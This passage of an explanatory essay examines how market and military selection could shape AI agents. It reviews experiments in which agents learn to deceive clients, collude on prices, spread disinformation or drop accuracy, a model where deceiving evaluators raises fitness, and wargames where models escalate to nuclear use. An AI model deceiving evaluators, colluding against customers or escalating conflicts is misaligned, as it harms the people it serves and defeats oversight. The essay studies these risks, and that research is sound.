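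Such an economy would have an unchosen goal, since it would keep pushing towards more production even if any single company dropped out. But selection need not be the main cause. The managers in Critch's story adopt the software because they can see that it is profitable. The story describes how such a process could work, but is not evidence that one is under way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. States that live on oil revenue depend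 less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

AI could remove this dependence even if it never disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI, and states to face similar pressure from their rivals. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks while people as a whole lose influence. For instance, a government whose security forces are machines does not have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd.

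Whether oversight really puts a company at a disadvantage depends on who pays for mistakes. Let oversight cost a fraction *c* of a company's yearly revenue, and let it prevent an accident that would otherwise happen with probability *p* each year and do damage worth *D* years of revenue. If the company has to pay a share *s* of the damage, oversight is worth its cost when

*s* × *p* × *D* > *c*.

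Suppose oversight costs 2% of revenue, and the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do damage worth ten years of revenue. The expected damage is then 10% of revenue a year, so a company that has to pay for all of it does better with oversight. A company that has to pay for only a tenth of it spends 2% of revenue on oversight to avoid an expected loss of 1%, so rivals that skip oversight will grow faster. Oversight saves a company money only if it has to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

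The law can therefore reverse the direction of selection by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the company in the example is worth one year of revenue, its expected loss is only 1% of revenue even when the law holds it fully liable, so liability alone won't make oversight profitable. Regulators can instead require oversight from every company, so that no company they regulate is at a disadvantage for having it. This works less well if companies can move abroad or influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping policy and public opinion.

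Owners are a weaker safeguard, because the process that Critch describes would make them rich for a long time. They might object to an AI that wasted their money, but they would have less reason to object to one that made money by harming other people. Customers have more influence as long as they do most of the spending and bad products harm them directly, as with airline passengers. They would lose that influence if AI replaced their jobs and companies earned most of their money from one another. Governments could tax the companies and give people an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

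Owners, customers and law still set the selection criteria for most companies, which is a good reason to doubt that market competition must already be producing selfish AI. This reasoning applies poorly to armies, because a defence ministry has no private owners, its customer is its own government, and no court can reliably punish it for harming foreigners.

States, however, are much harder to displace than companies, and war has eliminated very few of them since 1945. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to those who do not, but a country that keeps people in charge of its forces is unlikely to disappear soon as a result. Its government may still hand decisions to AI because it expects its rivals to do the same, but that would be a deliberate response to a threat, and a later government could reconsider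 it. Reversing the decision would become harder if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people stopped learning skills that they thought machines would soon replace, because few officers would then be able to plan a patrol themselves.

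## What have models and experiments with competing AI agents found?

Several groups of researchers have put AI agents into competition, and many of the agents became less honest or less useful. In most of these experiments, though, the agents or whoever was training them could see what was winning. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled this out in their experimental market, so their results come closest to showing what selection does by itself.

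### Two markets for arithmetic

The twenty agents were copies of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each started with 1,000 units of a made-up currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its instructions "with variation", and gave the new version to a new agent. They never told the agents or the model that rewrote the instructions how the market paid.

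Most of the original agents could not stay solvent under these rules. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time, and the original agents were right 37% of the time on average. They lost about 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt them in about five rounds. In the market that charged for output, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the original agents used about 309. The table gives averages over ten runs of each market, and over ten runs in which the experimenters removed agents at random.

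| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for output | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for output made the answers shorter, but it also made nine out of ten of them wrong. Agents in that market ended up with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", so they submitted answers without writing out the steps. In the market with fines, successful instructions included "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step".

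### How an unpriced trait can change

Accuracy collapsed because it was correlated with how much the agents wrote. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, so agents that wrote more tended to be right more often. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was about as strong in each market and when agents were removed at random, so it came from the model and not from the competition.

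In the market that charged for output, accurate agents tended to write more, pay more and go bankrupt sooner. In the terms of the Price equation, accuracy covaried negatively with success, even though right and wrong answers earned the same amount.

A benefits office that always kept its cheapest agents could lose accuracy in the same way, because agents that check whether a claim is genuine use more computing time. It could prevent this by penalising errors, provided that it could find them. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both rules, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The careful agents at the end of the first market were right 84 percentage points more often than the silent ones at the end of the second, and used 283 more tokens. If output costs 1 unit per token, being careful is more profitable when

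0.84 × fine > 283,

which means a fine of at least 337 per error. An office that detects only one error in ten would need a fine ten times as large.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that length and accuracy are correlated there. They therefore showed that selection can ruin a trait that nobody put a price on, but not how often this would happen in real markets. Other correlations are harder to foresee. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues cite the finding that further training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on tasks unrelated to code.

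### Why the experiment needed random removal

Under random removal, two agents left each round regardless of performance, and each new agent received a rewritten copy of a randomly chosen member's instructions. Accuracy rose in these runs, but this may have been chance (p = 0.12). Another possible explanation is that Claude tends to make instructions more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, which would make the answers longer and better. Biologists call such a tendency mutation bias. It belongs in the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes between parent and copy.

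The fairest measure of selection is therefore the gap between each market and random removal in the final round. Accuracy ended 27 percentage points higher than under random removal in the market with fines and 57 points lower in the market that charged for output, and both gaps were significant. By this measure, the drop from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for output understates the effect of selection, which may also have had to counteract a drift towards better answers. The extra length of the answers in the market with fines may not be due to selection at all, since they were not significantly longer than under random removal.

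*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies the same kind of bias in computer programs. In its experiments, language models rewrote a program 300 times in a row. The researchers accepted every valid version so that any convergence had to come from the rewriting.

Family trees provide further evidence of selection in the market that charged for output. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents in the final round descended from just one of the original twenty. This never happened under random removal. The largest family averaged 93% of the final population in the market, compared with 32% under random removal.

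The experiment used one model and one task, and the agents never traded, talked or fought with one another. Pilgrim and colleagues kept the design simple because agents that could deal with each other might have schemed or colluded. The researchers also adjusted some of the settings in a pilot run.

### Agents that learn to deceive

Agents can change much faster when they have access to results. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had accurate information about its own abilities, costs and timelines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, had only what the bidders told it. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

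When the original instructions did not mention deception, a single revision raised the share of contracts that GPT-5 won from 6% to 48%, and Qwen3-Max's share from 8% to 44%. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained false claims also rose, from 64% to 78%.

However, the agents were already deceptive at the start. The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Revision mostly made the existing deception more thorough and effective.

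Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from game theory for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Their experiment did not test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no agent replaced another. In the Price equation, all of the change would count as change within individual agents, and none as the result of some agents leaving more copies than others. The agents also knew they were being deceptive. Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in 80% of its reflections. When the agents were not guided towards either honesty or deception, they later recognised all of their own false statements.

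This difference affects what a supervisor can detect. A supervisor who read the bidding agents' reflections would find plans to deceive. The silent calculators had no plan to give bad answers, so a supervisor could find the problem only by checking the answers.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, but this is little evidence of how a truly honest bidder would do. By the study's count, Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, still made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four among agents that revised freely.

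### Messages that win an audience

Companies can also train a model on whatever customers respond to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way for sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

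In the second version, the trained Llama beat the untrained one in about 56% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The largest increase was on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou report this as a relative increase of 189%, but more than 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains did not depend entirely on the simulated audience.

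The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded falsehood directly. If false messages won more often because they were more vivid, falsehood was a correlated trait, like inaccuracy in the market that charged for output. Some results do not fit this explanation. Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the second version, even though its posts became more popular. In the first version, Qwen's sales barely rose, but it misrepresented products over 50% more often. The training itself may have caused some of the increase in falsehood. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would show how much, as random removal did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

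The selection in this experiment is among messages. The messages vary, the audience picks some, and training makes later messages resemble the ones it picked. People run the process to make the model more persuasive, so it counts as domestication. A company that did the same could end up with a dishonest model without asking for one, but it would know it was training for approval and could start checking for lies.

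### Rivals that learn not to compete

Competing agents can also learn not to compete with each other, at their customers' expense. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) simulated markets with two sellers, both run by GPT-5.2. Each seller saw the other's prices but could not communicate with it. Three times, another AI system studied the records from 30 periods in each of four markets and rewrote the advice that both sellers received.

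The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before they received any advice. The advice was to watch the gap between their prices, avoid ties, and raise prices when the other seller did. After they received it, their prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned if one company had controlled both products, but their total profit did not change significantly. The advice also worked in new markets.

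Nobody asked for collusion, and Tian forbade the adviser to pass secrets between the sellers through its advice. But the adviser's task was to increase the sellers' combined profit, and both followed the same advice, so an intelligent adviser would probably find ways for them to avoid undercutting each other. Selection between the sellers might have had the opposite effect, because a seller that undercuts its rival may take the rival's customers and outlast it.

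### When cooperation spreads

An earlier experiment, reported by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, combined selection with knowing adaptation. Agents meet in random pairs, and one of them may give away part of its resources. The other receives twice that amount. Everybody gains if everybody gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. The same two agents never meet twice, so giving benefits an agent only if it brings a good reputation. Donors can see what their partner recently gave, and what agents earlier in the chain of encounters gave before that.

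After twelve rounds, the richer half of the twelve agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, modified them and replaced the six that were eliminated. The agents knew that only the best half would survive. After ten generations, cooperation had risen in three of five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly in all five populations of GPT-4o, and it rose and then collapsed in several populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

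How much the first generation gave away seems to have mattered. It gave an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in the three Claude populations that succeeded, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This resembles the earlier example of punishment, in which cooperation spreads above a threshold and declines below it. Five runs are too few, however, to establish where the threshold lies.

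Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend resources to reduce a partner's. Populations of Claude agents became richer with this option and used it in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. Populations of Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became poorer. The same rule can therefore help one population cooperate and harm another.

Selection explains only part of the difference between the models. Generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude population and in two generations of the best GPT-4o population. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Claude may have tended to make strategies more generous whenever it modified them, and GPT-4o to make them less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility, and they had no comparison group in which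 survival was random.

Later work with newer models is less encouraging about cooperation in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where individual and common interests conflict. It assumed users would copy whichever agent set-ups earned the most. In large groups, selfish set-ups came to dominate all three games and left everyone worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games.

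Group size should matter, because small groups differ more from one another by chance and each cooperator in them gets back more of its own contribution. The study leaves out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching suppliers, both of which would slow the copying. Users in the study also see only what an agent earns, so they cannot prefer one for treating others well.

Other studies, reviewed in *The Energy Society* (2026), had mixed results on whether pressure makes agents more or less cooperative. Tonini and Galke found that competition between groups was essential for keeping agents cooperative. Dai and colleagues found that a struggle for survival could lead agents to form more cooperative societies. But when Ma and colleagues made agents debate for survival, the agents became too competitive and did worse at the task.

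Poor controls may explain some of the disagreement. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit in which most reported group effects among AI agents vanished or reversed under proper controls. The study itself found that agents' apparent favouritism towards their own group came largely from a task in which they gave up nothing by showing it. An experiment on loyal or hostile AI agents therefore needs to make them give something up to act on their loyalty or hostility, as a real ministry or firm would.

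### A theory of capability and deception

Mathematical models can follow selection for far longer than these experiments. In Harris's theory of AI systems that design their own successors, a system's fitness has two parts:

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D,

where *f*_C comes from real capability and *f*_D from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that the two parts vary independently, so that any available degree of capability can occur together with any available degree of deception. Under the conditions in which average fitness approaches its maximum, both parts must then approach their own maximum.

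Suppose capability can contribute at most 70 points to fitness and deception at most 30. If average fitness has reached 99, deception must be contributing at least 29 on average. A population of capable and honest systems could not score above 70, and equally capable but deceptive systems would displace it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If every point gained by deception lowered a system's capability by two points, the fittest system would be completely honest. Evaluators could try to create such a trade-off, for example by withdrawing computing power from systems they catch deceiving them. The penalty would have to outweigh the gains from undetected deception.

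A successful system can still be overtaken if it designs poor successors. Suppose one system earns enough computing power for three successors, but they and all their descendants earn enough for only one each. Another system and all its descendants earn enough for two each. In the tenth generation, the first system has three descendants and the second has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a system's descendants its lineage exponent. This rate determines which systems eventually take over, but evaluators who judge only current performance cannot see it.

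The theory leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code from different systems, and the systems' responses to people's behavior. All three already happen among the agents that companies use, so the theory describes one possible process and does not forecast what AI will become.

### Tests as a selection pressure

Developers use tests to decide which models to release and build on, so the tests also filter later models. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats each model as a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which can be good or bad for the world, and a test signal, which can raise or lower the model's score. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it is harmful but raises the score. The term does not imply intent, since the simulated models have none.

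In the simplest version, value and signal follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation *ρ*. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π).

The share of beliefs that raise the score but are harmful is 25% if the test is uninformative (*ρ* = 0), about 10% if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. With an uninformative test, selection raised the average share from 25% to 35%. The share moves towards 50% because selection removes beliefs that lower the score, and half of those that remain are harmful.

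The strength of selection had surprisingly little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the range that Eicher tried. A model's chance of reproducing was proportional to *e*^(*βF*), where *F* is its test score and *β* sets how much the score counts. A lead of 0.1 produces 11% more copies if *β* is 1 and about 4.5 times as many if *β* is 15. Relying more heavily on the same imperfect test mainly brought the population to its final state sooner.

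In a more complex version, beliefs came from three clusters: good beliefs with a high test signal, roughly neutral ones with a low signal, and harmful ones with a high signal. In one case Eicher highlights, the harmful cluster supplied only 10% of beliefs at the start, but 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Part of this increase is due to how beliefs were counted, because the final figure includes harmful beliefs from all three clusters. But the mechanism is plausible, since the test does not distinguish the good cluster from the harmful one and mostly eliminates the neutral beliefs.

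Eicher then tried several remedies. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and the population's true value fell. Making the test a better guide to true value over time lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell as well. Combining both remedies with mutation, which introduced new beliefs for selection to act on, worked best. It lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores.

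Eicher regards the drop in scores under the improved test as economically harmful. But in the simulation, the score measures only how good a model looks to its evaluators. A developer that adopts a more accurate test might have a better model to sell even though its published scores are lower. It would still be at a disadvantage if customers compared only the scores.

### From agents to institutions

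None of these experiments shows selection producing a tendency to seek power. The arithmetic agents could not have developed one, because they could only submit answers. The bidding agents could win contracts but could not use them to gain control over anything else.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated landscape where they gathered energy and reproduced until there were 60 of them. When they had to compete for resources, only agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash became aggressive. Once energy was plentiful and they could no longer reproduce, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stayed where they were, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. This exploration could be an early form of resource-seeking or just aimless movement. The differences between models suggest that the behaviour came from their training and did not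 evolve in the simulation.

The rules of survival can also change agents' behaviour without any evolution. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents were under moderate pressure to survive. The attacks disappeared when all agents survived and competed only for the chance to reproduce. The agents weren't told how to behave, and the study attributes their strategies to what the underlying model had learned from human writing. They seem to have recognised the kind of contest they were in and adapted to it.

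The experiments also can't answer questions about ministries or firms, because they copy and select instructions, messages or single agents rather than institutions. An institution has a budget, a division of labour and rules for choosing its own members. The groups of four in the study of cooperation are the closest equivalent, but they have none of these features.

A more direct test would use simulated firms, each with dozens of agents and its own rules for promoting and replacing them. New firms would copy the rules of successful ones with small changes, and nobody would tell the agents how firms succeed or fail. The agents could acquire computing power or authority that their work did not require. In a second set of runs, firms would fail at random. If firms accumulated more power only when they competed, selection would be the likely cause. The experimenters could then block the firms'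 way of gaining power. If the firms began to gain it another way, as the army in the opening example did when its government closed part of the border, they would have acquired a goal nobody chose.

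## Would competition among armed forces favour AI that escalates?

AI could make an army more aggressive if some systems escalate more than others and competition spreads the ones that do. Researchers have tested the first condition in simulated crises. The second is harder to check because armies publish little about how they choose and replace these systems.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI models act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with each model playing each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 moves, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

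In 95% of the games, at least one side made a move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked moves are ultimatums, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be slightly lower. In 76% of the games, a leader at least threatened the other side's major cities. Eight of the 30 moves were concessions, and no side ever chose one, even when losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent de-escalate only 25% of the time.

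Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. In games that could run for 40 turns, it reached the level of nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of the game, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

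Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war, but a leader deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's move to the highest level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that both games ended immediately, so nobody could respond to the news that the attack was unintended.

### The effect of rules and prompts

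Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities shifted much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the leaders another reason to use one. They could not see the numerical values assigned to the moves, but they could see the territory change. They lost troops and weapons when they fought, but the game did not count civilian deaths.

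The prompts also encouraged escalation. One read "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and others included warnings that the leaders would lose their allies or invite challenges around the world if they backed down. A human player who wanted to win this game might have used nuclear weapons too.

Models look much more restrained when they aren't playing for a score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to short scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results.

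Some of the difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap up to 95% has to come from something else, such as the rewards for escalating or the way each side reacts to the other.

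Alarming language alone seems to have a modest effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons significantly more often. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points. The country mattered more. Averaged over all models, the rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The answers also varied when the same escalation prompt was repeated five times. The models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

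Earlier studies also found both escalation and restraint. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five older models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. Military capacity grew in every scenario. But GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon, and GPT-3.5 used one in only about 0.2% of its actions when the game began without a conflict. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%.

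The scoring in that study makes it hard for a country to look peaceful. A peace move scores −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12 and a nuclear attack 60, so a country that makes three peace moves and one non-violent escalation still scores 6. The weights reflect how much harm a serious escalation could do, but they also mean that a country's score can rise while it is still pursuing diplomacy.

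A short instruction can make a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the game with a small model that had little safety training. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. However, the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. If the countries that escalated less also achieved less, an army that cared about results might delete the instruction.

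People are not always more cautious than AI. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. In a different game about Taiwan, described in Jaffer and Jones's *Artificial Instinct*, the people consistently escalated while the AI played defensively. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and were surprised that the AI players avoided war for several turns, though the players did carry out nuclear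 demonstrations.

Training data may partly explain why models are so ready to threaten. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. The language of a prompt can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

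Models therefore differ in how readily they escalate, so competition could favour some over others. But the same model can escalate readily in one situation and hold back in another, so which models competition favours depends on the situations in which armies test and use them.

### When ruthless play spreads

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tests how AI models fare against one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as conditions change. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

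After each round, the match ends with a probability *p* that the players know. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates earns 3/*p* points on average. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/*p* in total. Cooperation therefore earns more if

3/*p* > 4 + 1/*p*, so *p* < 1/2.

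If the chance of ending is 10%, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. If it is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection 5.3.

Each tournament began with two copies of ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and two copies of each of two AI models. After every phase, the experimenters multiplied a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the results and kept the total at 24. A strategy that scored 20% above average would go from two copies to about three. The table gives the results for the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

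| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini: cooperative moves | GPT: cooperative moves | Gemini: final copies | GPT: final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Steady cooperation did not hurt GPT in long matches, but it led to GPT's extinction in short ones. GPT's gain of one copy in the longest matches means little, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and the rounding could have produced it. The extinction is a much larger effect, and it agrees with the calculation above.

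Gemini, the model that took over, adapted to the length of the matches. It was almost as cooperative as GPT when matches were long, and its growth in short matches came from both its own planning and selection by the experimenters. If armies spread such a system, years of peaceful rivalry might give no sign of how it would behave once it expected the rivalry to end.

But defection in this game is a poor model of war. When both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of 3, whereas two countries at war can both lose far more than either could have won. Restraint survived in the hawk-dove game because a fight could do more harm than the prize was worth. A tournament with a small chance of ruin for both players would be a better guide to what armies might select.

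### From trials to imitation

Selection among armed forces has to work through trials, purchases, battlefield results, the growth of successful units and imitation by other countries, because no experimenter copies successful systems from one army to another. Each of these stages may reward something different.

When armed forces choose AI by trial, they select whichever system does best on what the testers score. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, has worked on adding language models to AFSIM, a program the military commonly uses to simulate weapons and conflicts. If an army had used Payne's games without a deadline as its trial, it would have bought Claude Sonnet 4, which beat every rival by escalating steadily, and rejected GPT-5.2 as too passive. With a deadline, it would have bought GPT-5.2, which won most of those games by escalating. Neither set of results would have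 shown how much the army's own population would have suffered for the victories.

The problem is older than language models. Rivera and colleagues cite 2021 research by Emery, which found that heavily automated wargames led to nuclear use more often than games where people made more of the decisions.

Speed is an explicit aim when armed forces buy AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect the armed forces' sensors and command systems, with AI sorting the data so that commanders can decide faster. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build such tools. A system that often asks for a second source, or recommends waiting a day, will tend to look slow beside one that proposes a target at once. Officials who wanted only speed could then end up with more aggressive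 advice, because aggressiveness would be correlated with the speed they selected for.

Armies count the battlefield results they can see, and Ukraine has gone further than most in linking these counts to supplies. Its drone units earn points for hits they can prove with video and exchange the points for more equipment. Successful units therefore get more drones, and their software and habits account for a growing share of the fighting. Ukraine adopted the scheme deliberately, in a war it was already fighting. But if a country at peace rewarded its border units the same way, units that found reasons to shoot would expand at the expense of units that kept the border calm.

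The Ukrainian scheme also shows that a points system can reward restraint. It has awarded many times more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. Avoiding a war would be harder to reward than taking prisoners, because there would be nothing to count or film.

Other countries see even less. They can watch footage of successful strikes, but they seldom learn about a crisis that a rival's software helped to calm. If they copy a system that gave another army cautious advice, it could give them much more aggressive advice. The models in the benchmark recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons about three times as often for North Korea as for the United States.

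### The rare-event problem

If armies judge AI mainly by frequent, small engagements, they may select systems that increase the risk of a catastrophic war. This is an inference from the fact that it takes much longer to learn about rare events than common ones. Nobody has followed a military AI system through this whole process.

Suppose a cautious system wins 50% of border clashes and an aggressive one wins 60%, but the aggressive system also raises an army's chance of a catastrophic war from 0.1% to 0.3% a year. By the usual statistical standards, an analyst would need records of about 400 clashes with each system to detect the difference in victories reliably. If ten armies used each system and each army had 20 clashes a year, that would take two years. To detect the difference in catastrophic wars, the analyst would need almost 8,000 years of service with each system, which would take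 the same armies nearly eight centuries.

An army using the aggressive system would win two more clashes a year, but its yearly risk of catastrophic war would rise by 0.2 percentage points. The system is therefore the worse choice if a catastrophic war is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing a clash. Yet if 20 armies used it for ten years, there would be about a 55% chance that no catastrophic war occurred. In that case, the armies would have seen only the system's benefit, about 400 extra victories.

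A catastrophe might come too late to correct the mistake of favouring AI that escalates. If two nuclear powers destroyed each other, two aggressive systems would go out of use, but the people who could have learned from the war might also be dead. Smaller wars would not correct the mistake either, because defeat now rarely destroys a state.

The danger is hard to estimate from history. Payne observes that every nuclear crisis on record ended without a nuclear attack, which may mean that leaders are strongly restrained or that they have been lucky. Panda and Reddie note that strategists use wargames because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, but if the games themselves reward escalation, they can't make up for the missing evidence.

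There is also evidence against the inference, because armies can learn from near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but the Indian air force dismissed three officers over it. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals within a year. Accidents and false alarms are much more common than wars, so a ministry that recorded them carefully would need far fewer than 8,000 years to spot a dangerous system. But if a system made a reckless threat and the enemy backed down, the ministry might record a success instead of a near miss.

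Governments can also act on foresight. They have kept tight control of nuclear weapons for decades without first experiencing a nuclear war. President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 after the general publicly pressed for a wider war against China, even though MacArthur had won one of the most admired victories of the Korean War only months earlier. A government could likewise remove an AI system that put it at risk of a war it did not want, however many clashes the system had won.

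The inference also assumes that the systems that win small engagements are the ones that escalate in a crisis. Nobody has measured this, and the benchmark gives some reason to doubt it. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's behaviour on one kind of nuclear question often did not predict its behaviour on another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. If skill at finding targets is unrelated to the advice a model gives in a crisis, selecting models for that skill would favour neither escalation nor restraint. Researchers could check by testing the same models on both targeting and crisis advice.

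### Pressures towards restraint

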